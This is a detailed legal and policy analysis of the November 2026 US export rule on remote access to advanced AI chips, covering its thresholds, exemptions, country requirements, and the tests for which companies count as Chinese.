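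If Datasection orders another 10,000 chips for Osaka and tells its supplier that they are for Tencent, the supplier needs a licence to deliver them. Tencent's later use of the chips is the reason for the requirement, but BIS regulates the delivery. The supplier would need the licence whether Tencent's engineers connected from Shenzhen or flew to Osaka with their data.

BIS can probably block a shipment of new chips because of who the buyer plans to rent them to, without new legislation. The 2018 Act covers the delivery of a server to a foreign data centre, and BIS has long made licences depend on what the buyer will do with the goods, as in its controls on supercomputers, weapons and military intelligence. An opponent could argue that BIS is using its power over goods to regulate a service that Congress left out of the Act, and could cite the House vote on the Remote Access Security Act as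 evidence that BIS lacked the power. But that bill would give BIS power over access even when nothing is delivered, and BIS doesn't need that power to stop a shipment.

The argument is harder to make when the chips are already abroad. Datasection might buy servers for Japanese customers, lose those customers a year later and rent the machines to Tencent. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule can require a licence for switching from a permitted use to large-scale service for Chinese companies, even if the chips' current owner had no part in the original sale. BIS can call the switch an in-country transfer, because that term includes a change of use within a foreign country.

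Datasection could reply that the use had not changed, because it was still renting out computing power, only to a different customer. BIS had also spent years treating cloud customers as buyers of a service, which makes it awkward to call Tencent the new user of the hardware. I think BIS has the better argument only if a court accepts that it may define a use partly by who benefits from it, as the military-intelligence controls already do.

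### Rentals that began before the rule

The legal basis is weakest for a data centre that was already serving a Chinese company when the rule took effect. The chips don't move, and neither their use nor their user changes. The rule nevertheless gives such data centres 90 days to get a licence, and those that continue the service without one will "face future export restrictions". BIS clearly can restrict future supplies, but it would have more trouble showing that a Japanese company breaks the law by continuing a contract that was lawful when it signed.

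The threat of losing future supplies may be enough to deter a cloud company that replaces its chips every few years and needs Nvidia's help to keep them running. A company set up to serve one customer for three years has less to lose.

The rule also contains statements about the legal status of data centres that previously gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster call these statements "significant but contestable" and advise companies to consider their enforcement risk. Suppliers could face penalties for deliveries they made years ago if the deployment broke the rules in force at the time, but if it was lawful, BIS can only restrict future conduct.

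The older advice makes it hard to argue that these deployments were illegal in general. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing cloud capacity was not subject to its rules, and companies relied on that in their planning. Particular deployments could still have been unlawful, for instance if a supplier knew that the customer was working for a military-intelligence agency or if the supposed owner of the chips was really a Chinese company's subsidiary.

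A company would have few grounds for challenging the rule in court. It would have to argue that BIS had exceeded the powers Congress gave it or had violated the Constitution. Showing that BIS had reasoned badly or skipped a round of public comment would not be enough, because the 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies usually sue federal agencies. An existing rental would make a better test case than a new shipment. If Congress passes an explicit requirement on remote access, the argument about BIS's powers will matter much less for future rentals, though it could still determine the outcome of disputes about past ones.

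The rule's authorship is also odd. BIS (2026) stated in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The outside authorship probably doesn't affect the rule's validity, because BIS issued it under its own regulations, but it may help explain why the rule departs from BIS's longstanding advice.

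### A chip that never leaves the United States

Suppose an American cloud company installs 10,000 B200s in Virginia and rents them to a Chinese company, whose engineers log in from Beijing. If the chips came from an American factory, nobody has exported them. If they came from Taiwan, bringing them to Virginia was an import rather than a reexport, because a reexport must go from one foreign country to another. The rental can't be an in-country transfer either, since that term applies only within a foreign country.

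The hardware approach therefore does not cover this case. BIS said the November rule targeted remote computing through data centres "in third countries", which fits this reading. The catch-all controls still bar the American company from knowingly supporting a Chinese weapons programme, but they do not cover ordinary commercial training.

The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled some of this work by restricting exports of the weights of certain closed AI models, whose developers have not published the weights. If a Chinese company had trained such a model in Virginia, it could have needed a licence to send the weights to Beijing, even though the chips stayed in Virginia. The November 2026 rule removed that control.

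The omission is somewhat less dangerous than it looks because the US government can more easily make an American provider cut off a customer. But the customer can keep any model it trained before losing access.

The House version of the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require the cloud company in the Virginia case to get a licence, once the Secretary had made the finding of serious risk. It would apply because the chips are subject to the EAR while they are in the United States and the engineers in Beijing are using them remotely over a network. The Senate version would also cover the rental, as long as the Chinese company rented the machines and not a managed training service.

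## What the November 2026 remote access rule requires

The remote access rule added section 744.24 to the EAR on 19 November 2026. The section requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS calls this "a logical extension of existing controls", meaning the 2023 licence requirement for sales to Chinese companies anywhere in the world. BIS had confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the 2023 requirement was still in force, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

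The Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which wrote the rule, call AI "Super Intelligence" or "SI", following an executive order, so an "advanced SI semiconductor" is an advanced AI chip.

### Which deliveries need a licence

The control covers the chips and computers in entries 3A090 and 4A090 of the Commerce Control List, along with their associated software and technology. It also covers related entries such as 5A992.z, where BIS classifies servers that contain the same chips but also have encryption functions. Morrison Foerster notes an exception for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip.

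Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, so BIS relies on its foreign direct product rule to control shipments such as those from Taiwan to Japan. When BIS repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November, it kept the provision that applies the foreign direct product rule to advanced chips whatever their destination. Without that provision, many deliveries to data centres in countries such as Japan would probably have fallen outside the new control.

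A supplier can't avoid the control by building American chips into a larger product. Foreign-made goods normally fall outside the EAR if controlled American parts make up no more than a set share of their value, usually 25 per cent. Morrison Foerster explain that this "de minimis" exclusion doesn't apply if anyone in the supply chain has knowledge of a prohibited use. A European company that installs American chips in a prefabricated data-centre module may therefore need a licence to ship it, even if the chips make up very little of its value.

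The supplier must have "knowledge" at the time of the transaction. Under the EAR's general definition, this includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer such awareness if a supplier deliberately avoids finding out. A server maker that has seen Datasection's contract with Tencent clearly has knowledge. If the order mentions only "enterprise customers in Asia", whether the server maker has knowledge depends on what else it has learned.

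The rule covers data centres in any country and access that is "direct or indirect". Tencent reportedly rented Datasection's chips through a third party, which would make no difference under this wording. The computing power must also be provided "to or for" the Chinese company. The word "for" probably covers managed training, because the provider runs the job on the customer's behalf.

Finally, the amount of computing power must be "significant", which means an aggregate TPP greater than 12 million. BIS's descriptions of the control differ on whose use counts towards this total. One refers to computing power for "an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, and another to "companies" of that kind. If two unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 400 H100s in the same building, each has an aggregate TPP of 6.3 million. Neither exceeds the limit alone, but together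 they do, so a cautious provider would add them up.

Read literally, the requirement can also affect a data centre's other customers, because it depends on what the data centre provides, not on who will use each chip. If a site in Osaka provided more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies, a supplier that knew this would need a licence to send any further advanced chips there, even for a Japanese bank. This may be why Morrison Foerster advise companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

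BIS will review applications for remote access case by case. It still presumes denial when a Chinese company wants to own the same chips outside China, so renting keeps some of its old advantage. A Chinese company that wants to use 5,000 B200s in Osaka has a better chance if a Japanese firm buys them and rents them out.

### The threshold in chips and training runs

The H100 and H200 each have a TPP of 15,832, so a Chinese company can rent up to 757 of these chips at one site without exceeding the limit. The table gives the equivalent numbers for other Nvidia hardware, based on Nvidia's published speeds without sparsity.

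| Hardware | Approximate TPP | Largest number within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 757 |
| Server with eight H100s | 126,656 | 94 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 333 |
| GB200 rack with 72 Blackwell chips | 2.9 million | 4 |
| GB300 rack with 72 newer Blackwell chips | 4.3 million | 2 |

The limit is tighter for the GB300 because BIS counts whichever bit length gives the highest result, and Nvidia made that chip especially fast on 4-bit numbers. Developers mostly train on 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, and the GB300 is little faster than the GB200 on those. A customer that trains on GB300s therefore gets roughly half as much useful computing power within the limit as one that trains on GB200s.

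For Nvidia's Rubin chips, which the company presented in January 2026, the limit is about one rack. Nvidia quotes two 4-bit speeds for a rack of 72 Rubins. The speed for training models gives a TPP of about 10 million, and the speed for running them gives about 14 million, so whether a single rack exceeds the threshold depends on which speed BIS accepts.

All the large rentals that journalists have uncovered are well over the limit. INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Jakarta are about seven times the limit, Datasection's 15,000 are at least 45 times, and ByteDance's planned 36,000 are more than 100 times. If each of the 300 servers that the engineers with the suitcases used in Malaysia held eight H100s, even those would have been about three times the limit.

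A cluster of 757 H100s is still useful. Over 90 days it provides about 1.64 million GPU-hours (757 × 24 × 90), where a GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour. At 40 per cent utilisation, it would perform about 2.4 × 10^24 operations in that time.

For comparison, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million GPU-hours to train V3, the language model it released in December 2024. It used H800s, which compute as fast as H100s. The cluster of 757 H100s could do 59 per cent of that work in 90 days and all of it in about five months. DeepSeek's figure leaves out its earlier research and experiments, so developing such a model from scratch would take longer.

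Improving a good model can take much less computing than training it did. DeepSeek used about 147,000 more GPU-hours to turn V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, according to its R1 paper in *Nature*. The cluster could provide those GPU-hours in eight days. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so a start-up could improve one of those models instead of training its own from scratch.

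A limit of this size is a much greater obstacle to training the largest models, because a run of 10^26 operations would take the same cluster more than ten years.

Running a finished model for customers is easier to do within the limit than training one. DeepSeek disclosed in early 2025 that it served all users of V3 and R1 with an average of about 1,800 H800s, which generated 168 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in a day. A cluster just within the limit could have handled about two-fifths of that. On these figures, 12,000,000 TPP is low enough to stop a company from training at the frontier but not from offering a fairly popular chatbot, although BIS says it wants to prevent access at a level that can be used for "training or running" advanced models.

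The length of the rental doesn't affect the calculation, because TPP measures speed. A company that rents 757 H100s for a year gets 6.6 million GPU-hours, more than twice what DeepSeek used for V3, and its provider needs no licence under this control. A company that rents 1,000 for a week gets only 168,000 GPU-hours but exceeds the limit. A cap on total GPU-hours would match the amount of training better, but providers would find it harder to apply because they would have to predict how long each customer will rent.

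The threshold may still change because BIS issued the measure as an interim final rule, which took effect immediately but is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key issues for companies to raise.

### Rentals that grow, and rentals that already existed

The control also covers later changes of use, so a rental that starts under the limit can later need a licence. If a South Korean cloud company rents 500 H100s to a Chinese start-up and the start-up asks for 1,000 a year later, the increase needs a licence even if the cloud company already has the chips. The data centre's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, is responsible for getting the licence.

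For data centres that were already over the limit when the rule took effect, the 90-day deadline falls on 17 February 2027. BIS requires them to obtain the licence by then, so a pending application would apparently not be enough. A conditional 30-day allowance also covers shipments that were in transit when the rule took effect.

If Tencent used all 15,000 of Datasection's chips at 40 per cent utilisation throughout the 90 days before the deadline, it could complete a training run of about 10^26 operations. It would keep the resulting model even if BIS then refused Datasection a licence.

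### The exemption for recommender systems

The new control doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose which videos a social media app shows or which products an online shop suggests. BIS says it exempted them because they "do not pose the same national security threat". The exemption could be worth a lot to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommendations, and to Chinese online retailers with customers abroad. These companies can rent any number of chips for this purpose from a Japanese firm, and neither the firm nor its supplier needs a licence.

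The chips that rank videos can also train language models. Suppose ByteDance rents 5,000 B200s in Osaka to rank videos, and after a year uses half of them to train a language model. Those 2,500 chips have an aggregate TPP of 90 million, far over the limit. Under the provision on later changes of use, the data centre needs a licence before the switch. But a provider that rents out whole machines may not notice the change, particularly if the customer trains its language model only at night, when fewer people are watching videos.

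A system that recommends products and also does other work is harder to classify. An online retailer might train a large language model on product descriptions and customer reviews, use it to recommend products, and later use the same model to write software. BIS's examples don't help much because they list the kinds of companies that use recommender systems, not the technical features that distinguish those systems. A lenient reading would exempt the whole training run because the model recommends products. A stricter reading would exempt only models that can do nothing else, which would better serve BIS's stated purpose.

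The exemption covers only the new control on remote access. A Chinese company that wants to own its recommender servers abroad still needs a licence under the 2023 rule. A Malaysian firm that imports chips to run recommendations for ByteDance also needs a licence, because of a separate requirement for Malaysia.

### Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil

Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any of these five countries, regardless of the customer or the number of chips. BIS says the countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement mainly addresses smuggling, but it also affects renting. A Malaysian firm with no Chinese parent could import B200s freely last summer, but now needs a licence even if it intends to rent all of them to Malaysian hospitals.

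Malaysia and Indonesia were obvious choices, given the INF Tech and ByteDance deals and the suspiciously expensive servers that China imports from both countries. Public evidence makes a less clear case for Brazil, since researchers have documented no large rentals or main smuggling routes there. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also says it may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion.

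Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement, on condition of monthly reports, according to Stan. Morrison Foerster says that whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must file the reports. Under the exemption, an American cloud company can keep expanding in Malaysia while its local competitors wait for licences. The exemption doesn't cover the control on remote access, so the American company still needs a licence to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP there to a Chinese customer.

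The following table applies the rules to deliveries of B200s from Taiwan. It assumes that the supplier knows the facts and that the site has no other Chinese customers.

| Buyer and location | Intended use | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese firm in Osaka | 5,000 chips for Japanese customers | No |
| Japanese firm in Osaka | 300 chips for a Chinese AI developer | No: the aggregate TPP is 10.8 million |
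| Japanese firm in Osaka | 5,000 chips for a Chinese AI developer | Yes, since November 2026 |
| Japanese firm in Osaka | 5,000 chips for a Chinese retailer's recommender system | No |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Osaka | Any | Yes, since November 2023 |
| Malaysian firm in Malaysia | Any | Yes, since November 2026 |
| American firm in Malaysia | 5,000 chips for Malaysian customers | No, if the reports are filed |
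| American firm in Malaysia | 5,000 chips for a Chinese AI developer | Yes, since November 2026 |

For other destinations, the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule restores the earlier requirement that suppliers get a licence for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, had also added licence exceptions alongside its wider controls, and BIS has now removed a number of them.

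The November rule also makes a chip designer's location matter more. A company that can't buy Nvidia's chips might design its own and pay a factory such as TSMC to make them. Factories and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips belong to the strictest class, 3A090.a, unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer or they can overcome the presumption another way. The rule leaves fewer ways to overcome it if the designer is in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence. A Chinese company would therefore gain less from setting up a design firm in Singapore.

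### One customer, several providers

The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A provider that runs sites in Tokyo and Osaka as one system can't put 500 H100s for the same Chinese customer in each, because the total of 1,000 chips would be over the limit.

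Now suppose the customer rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers. It has 7,000 chips, with an aggregate TPP of about 111 million, but no single site exceeds the limit. If the sites have no connection with one another, this wording doesn't require any of the providers to get a licence.

The answer is less certain if the customer connects the ten clusters itself. "Linked" includes links over a digital network, so BIS could argue that the customer's own software had turned the clusters into a unified whole. Even then, neither a provider nor its supplier would have the "knowledge" that the rule requires unless the provider knew about the other nine clusters, and the customer has no reason to tell it.

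Splitting the chips up makes it harder to train one large model, because the chips must exchange results constantly and connections between cities are much slower than those inside a building. Developers have found ways to train with less communication, but they still lose some efficiency. But ten clusters can run ten separate experiments without being connected. Serving customers is easier still, since each cluster can hold a copy of the model and handle a share of the queries. At its busiest in early 2025, DeepSeek's service needed about 2,200 chips, which would have fitted within the limit if split across three unrelated data centres.

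### Paid queries to a hosted model

A Chinese company that rents chips to run its own chatbot clearly has access to computing power. It is less clear whether a company has access if it only sends queries to a model that someone else runs. For example, an American developer might run its own model on 5,000 H100s in Japan, with Chinese companies sending enough queries to keep 1,000 of those chips busy.

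BIS's descriptions of the control don't settle whether the developer needs a licence in this case, but the argument that it doesn't would be stronger. BIS justifies the rule by comparing remote use of a chip with possession of it, and a customer who sends a query has very little of an owner's control. These customers receive only text and can't choose the model, install software or train anything on the chips, so calling this access to computing power stretches the term. The argument for requiring a licence is that the 1,000 chips are used to serve Chinese companies, and the control covers computing power provided "to or for" them, directly or indirectly. BIS also lists running advanced models among the things it wants to prevent.

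If the control did cover queries, it would do little to stop Chinese companies from distilling the developer's model into their own. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train smaller models to imitate R1. If each were 10,000 tokens long, a cluster like DeepSeek's own could generate them in about an hour, and around three chips could do it in a month. Because this takes so little computing power, a developer that wanted to stop distillation would have to look for suspicious patterns in the queries.

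### How far the rule is from a full ban

In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, calls the rule "an important step". A full ban would have to remove the threshold and the recommender exemption, cover chips in American data centres and end the licensed sales of H200s to China. It would also have to replace case-by-case review with refusal of every application.

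Companies that train large models would find it hard to avoid the licence requirement by keeping their rentals below the threshold. ByteDance would need 109 unlinked data centres, each with no other large Chinese customer, to replace the 36,000 B200s in its Malaysian plan with rentals that need no licence under the remote access control. Replacing all the capacity that Chinese companies may rent, which IAPS puts at up to 670,000 H100-equivalents, would take almost 900 such data centres. Few countries have that many suitable sites, and managing so many contracts would be expensive.

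BIS's licensing decisions could leave a much larger gap. BIS also reviews H200 sales to China case by case, and by May 2026 it had approved about a quarter of the chips requested. If it approved the same share of 670,000 rented H100-equivalents, Chinese companies would keep access to more than 170,000, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 17 days.

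## Which companies count as Chinese

Under the remote access rule, a customer's use counts towards the limit of 12,000,000 TPP only if the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The older controls on buying chips abroad use the same test. This test can be hard to apply because large Chinese companies often have complicated structures. ByteDance's ultimate parent is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, but ByteDance runs much of its business from Beijing and says that international investors own about 60 per cent of it. Depending on which of these facts a law used, ByteDance could count as a Cayman, Chinese or mostly foreign-owned company.

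A law could classify a company as Chinese based on where it is incorporated, where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered, how much of it parties on US restriction lists own, or where its beneficial owners live or hold citizenship. Beneficial owners are the individuals who ultimately own or control a company, regardless of who is named on its papers.

### Place of incorporation

A company's place of incorporation is the country or territory under whose law it exists. This is the easiest test to apply, because a registration certificate normally shows where a company is incorporated. The EAR use incorporation to help decide which companies are US persons, but the chip controls on Chinese companies abroad do not rely on it.

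A test based on where a company is registered would miss too many Chinese companies. Tencent and Alibaba, like ByteDance, have a Cayman company at the top. Their operating subsidiaries in China would count as Chinese, but the Cayman company and any subsidiary in Singapore would not. A Chinese company that did count could register a new company elsewhere for a few thousand dollars. The test would also cover the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign carmakers and banks, although chips sent to them in China already need a licence because of the destination.

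### Headquarters and the ultimate parent

Since November 2023, the chip controls have depended on where a company is headquartered, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) defines neither "headquartered" nor "ultimate parent company". The bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) on its chip rules include several worked scenarios, but these only state where each company is headquartered.

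In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), a case about courts' jurisdiction over companies, the US Supreme Court held that a company's principal place of business is where its officers direct, control and coordinate its activities. This should normally be the headquarters, but an office that the company uses only for board meetings does not qualify. BIS doesn't have to adopt this definition, but if it did, a company with an address in Singapore and its executives in Beijing would still count as Chinese.

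The definition matters most for companies that leave China. Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent (software that carries out tasks for its user), began in China and moved its head office and core engineers to Singapore in 2025. That December, the American company Meta announced that it was buying Manus. Even before any sale, Manus had a good case that its headquarters were in Singapore, because the people who ran it had moved there. The test is where a company's headquarters are now, so a company that really moves them stops being Chinese at once, unless it still has a Chinese parent.

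The test also doesn't depend on where a company's other staff work. Suppose a Singapore company has a research team in Shenzhen that trains a model on 5,000 B200s in Osaka. If the company's management and ultimate parent are both outside China, its use doesn't count towards the limit in the remote access rule, even though everyone using the chips is in China.

The ultimate-parent test stops a Chinese company from escaping the controls by opening a subsidiary abroad with its own head office. But without a definition of "parent", it is unclear how large a stake makes one company the parent of another. American merger-notification rules treat a company as controlled by whoever holds at least half of its voting shares or has a contractual right to appoint at least half of its directors. If BIS used that standard, a Singapore joint venture between three unrelated Chinese companies with stakes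 of 40, 30 and 30 per cent might have no parent. It would then count as Singaporean if its managers worked in Singapore, even though it was wholly Chinese-owned.

The test also covers only parent companies, not individual owners. Suppose a Shanghai businesswoman personally owns both an AI developer in Shanghai and a data-centre firm in Singapore. Neither company is the other's parent, and she is a person rather than a company with a headquarters, so the Singapore firm doesn't count as Chinese. It can use the chips for its own business, but it can't freely rent them on the Shanghai developer's behalf, because the remote access rule covers computing power provided indirectly "to or for" a Chinese company.

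### Control by contract

A company can control another without owning any of its shares. Chinese internet groups have done this for years, because Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of some online services. Typically, a Chinese firm holds the operating licence, and its shareholders sign contracts that give a Cayman company their votes, the firm's profits and an option to buy their shares if the law allows it.

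The same contracts could give a Chinese company control of a firm abroad. For example, a Shenzhen company could lend a Singaporean the money to start a data-centre firm, then take the voting rights, the profits and an option to buy the shares, while the Singaporean remained the owner on paper.

It is unclear whether the Shenzhen company would be the data-centre firm's "ultimate parent". BIS's January 2026 policy on H200 sales requires that the American laboratory testing the chips not be "under the control of" a Chinese company. The data-centre firm could argue that BIS would have used similar words elsewhere if it had wanted to cover control by contract. BIS could reply that the remote access rule requires data centres and exporters to investigate "direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in China. But that wording describes only what they must investigate, and the licence requirement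 itself mentions only headquarters and ultimate parents.

Congress has written broader definitions for other purposes. For semiconductor subsidies, the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* defines "foreign entity" to include anyone "owned by, controlled by, or subject to the jurisdiction or direction of" a foreign government or company, and anyone who acts at the request of one. This definition would cover the Singaporean's firm. But it could also cover an independent contractor who does a single job for a Chinese customer, so it is too broad for deciding who may own a server.

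### The Affiliates Rule

The tests described so far cover any company from China, but the Entity List restricts only parties that BIS has named, such as Huawei. For most of the list's history, a listing covered a company's branches in the same country, because a branch is legally part of the company, but did not automatically cover legally distinct subsidiaries. A listed company could therefore set up a new firm and buy through it until BIS listed that firm too.

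The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, was meant to end this. From 29 September 2025, a foreign company came under Entity List restrictions automatically if listed parties owned at least 50 per cent of it. The rule applied the same ownership test to subsidiaries of companies on BIS's list of military end users and of certain parties under Treasury sanctions. BIS took the 50 per cent threshold from the Treasury's sanctions office so that exporters could use checks they already had.

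Exporters must add together all the stakes that listed parties hold in a company, whether directly or through other companies. If Huawei owned 30 per cent of a Singapore firm and another listed company owned 25 per cent, the total would be 55 per cent and the firm would be restricted. If an unlisted company held the 25 per cent instead, the total would be only 30 per cent. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), a company restricted because of its owners also counts as a restricted owner of other companies. The restrictions can therefore pass down a long chain of subsidiaries.

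An unlisted parent stays unrestricted even if its subsidiary is on the list, according to Kharon, a company that sells ownership data. Kharon adds that a company is not restricted if listed parties control it but own less than 50 per cent. Shared directors or a large minority stake is a "red flag" that the exporter must investigate before shipping. An exporter that can't work out how much of a customer belongs to listed parties must resolve the question, apply for a licence or find an exception. Liability is strict, so an honest mistake about ownership can still be a violation. The remote access rule, by contrast, applies only to suppliers with "knowledge".

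Selling to a front for a listed company is unlawful even without the Affiliates Rule. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* cites a general prohibition on dealing in goods when the seller knows or has reason to know that a violation is about to occur. A seller that learns its customer is buying for Huawei can't justify the sale on the grounds that the customer has a different owner on paper.

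The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it. The suspension began on 10 November 2025 and was to last a year, in connection with the trade deal between the United States and China, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2025). It was due to end on 9 November 2026, a week before President Trump left for Asia to meet Xi Jinping. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) prolonged it through 10 January 2027 without giving a reason. The rule will return after that date unless BIS extends the suspension again.

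Even if it were in force, the rule would do little to define which companies are Chinese, because it counts only shares held by listed parties, and most Chinese companies and citizens are not listed. A Singapore firm wholly owned by an unlisted investor in Shanghai has no listed ownership, and neither does a subsidiary of Tencent, which is not on the Entity List. The ultimate-parent test covers Tencent's subsidiary but not the Shanghai investor's firm.

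For AI chips, the Affiliates Rule would mainly add joint ventures to the companies covered. If Huawei and an Emirati company each owned half of a data-centre firm in Dubai, the firm's ultimate parent might be unclear, but Huawei's 50 per cent stake would be enough for the rule to apply. The rule also matters for goods other than chips, since Entity List restrictions often cover everything subject to the EAR.

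### Where the owners live, and which passports they hold

A test based on beneficial owners would classify a company by the people who ultimately own or control it, even if they do so through other companies. The controls on chip sales and remote access have no such test. The Corporate Transparency Act, a US law against anonymous companies, defines a beneficial owner as an individual who exercises "substantial control" over a company or owns or controls at least 25 per cent of it. A chip rule could use this definition, but would still have to specify what makes an owner Chinese.

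Residence and citizenship tests can classify the same person differently. A Chinese citizen who has lived in Singapore for ten years counts as Chinese under a citizenship test but not under a residence test. A Canadian who lives in Shanghai counts only under a residence test.

A chip ban on every company with beneficial owners in China has no prominent supporters. Even the *SAFE Chips Act of 2025*, a bill before the U.S. Congress, contains no test of who a company's beneficial owners are. It would require the Commerce Department to refuse every licence, but only for deliveries to China and other adversary countries, and to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent there.

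Another bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), comes closest. Representative Brian Mast introduced it in December 2025, and a Senate bill, also called the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), followed in April. Mast's original text would have let "trusted" American companies send chips to their own data centres in most countries without a licence. To qualify, a company could have no more than 10 per cent of its "ultimate beneficial ownership" held by "any entity" that mainly lives, has its legal home or does most of its business in China or another country of concern.

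This limits who can receive the exemption, so an American company with too much Chinese ownership would lose it but could still apply for licences. The 10 per cent limit is also ambiguous. If it applies to each entity separately, five unrelated Chinese investors could hold half the company between them. If it applies to all of them together, it is strict for a publicly traded company.

The Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act might reach further, because it covers anyone "subject to the jurisdiction" of China's government. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all citizens to assist with intelligence work, so the US government could argue that a Chinese citizen in Singapore is subject to China's jurisdiction. A narrower reading would include only people and companies that China can bring before its courts.

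The United States has used citizenship to define Chinese companies in its restrictions on American investment abroad. The law firm Davis Polk described the original proposal as covering investments in companies "owned by Chinese citizens or companies". The Treasury's final rule, which took effect in January 2025, applied when Chinese persons together held at least half of a company's shares or votes. It counted citizens and permanent residents of China as Chinese persons, unless they were also citizens or permanent residents of the United States.

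Private companies have adopted ownership tests too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in September 2025 that it would refuse service to companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they operate. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reports Anthropic's concern that foreign subsidiaries could obtain its technology for military use. In testimony to the Senate, Anthropic's Chhabra (2025) described the test as majority ownership "by entities headquartered in those regions". This would cover the joint venture with three Chinese owners and no clear parent. As worded, it would still miss a company that a Chinese citizen owns personally. The test also governs access to models, not chips.

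### Five hard cases

The table applies the tests to five companies, assuming none of their owners is on a US restriction list. The last column uses a 50 per cent threshold unless otherwise stated.

| Company | Incorporated in China? | Headquarters in China? | Ultimate parent in China? | Half owned by listed parties? | Beneficial owners Chinese? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman group run from Beijing | No | Yes | Yes, including for its foreign subsidiaries | No | Not if foreign investors hold most of the shares |
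| Start-up that moved from China to Singapore, such as Manus | No, if the top company is foreign | No, if its management really moved | No, unless a Chinese company still owns it | No | By residence, no, if the main owners moved too; by citizenship, yes, if Chinese founders hold a majority |
| Singapore company whose owner is a Chinese citizen living there | No | No | No | No | By residence, no; by citizenship, yes |
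| Singapore fund with 3,000 investors in China who each hold 0.01 per cent | No | No | No | No | No at 50 per cent; yes at a combined 10 per cent |
| Singapore firm that a Shenzhen company controls by contract | No | Only if it is run from Shenzhen | Unclear | No | By shares, no; by control, yes, if the people behind the Shenzhen company are Chinese |

A test of the owners' nationality can't replace the headquarters test. On its own account of its shareholders, ByteDance, whose parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, would not count as Chinese under a 50 per cent ownership threshold. Some other large Chinese technology companies, which have sold shares to investors around the world, might not either. A ban based only on the owners' nationality could therefore exempt some of the companies it was most meant to cover, while applying to a Chinese immigrant's small business in Singapore.

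The current rules are quite generous to that small business. Its owner could install 5,000 B200s in Osaka for the company's own use without the supplier needing a licence. The company could also rent any number of chips from a Japanese provider, and they would not count towards the limit on remote access. It would need a licence to install the chips in Singapore, like any other local company, because the rules require one in the five countries with a high risk of diversion.

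Chinese investors together own 30 per cent of the fund, but none of them influences what it buys, so treating it as Chinese would do little for security. A test that counted any stake would be unworkable, since one person in China with a single share of Nvidia would give Nvidia a Chinese beneficial owner.

### What a broader test would add

The main argument for adding a test of beneficial owners is that the current rule leaves wealthy individuals an obvious way around it. The chairman of a Chinese AI company could set up a Singapore company in his own name, hire some of his engineers to work there and rent a large cluster. The Singapore company would have no Chinese parent. If it trained a model and published the weights, the chairman's company in China could use them, and it would be hard to prove that anyone had provided the computing power "for" the Chinese company.

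Known cases support this argument only modestly. The customers in the three large rentals that journalists uncovered were INF Tech, Tencent and ByteDance. All three are reportedly headquartered in China, so the current test already covers them.

It also covers most purchases through offshore subsidiaries. According to BIS, these sales have needed a licence since November 2023, although Tom's Hardware described the guidance BIS published in May 2026 as closing a loophole. Tom's Hardware also relayed one source's estimate that Chinese companies had bought "hundreds of thousands" through subsidiaries abroad, but the article doesn't make clear whether this means chips or servers. Sellers that knew who the parent companies were had broken an existing rule, so better enforcement would have helped more than a new definition. BIS also let genuine data-centre operators keep using chips they already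 had until further notice.

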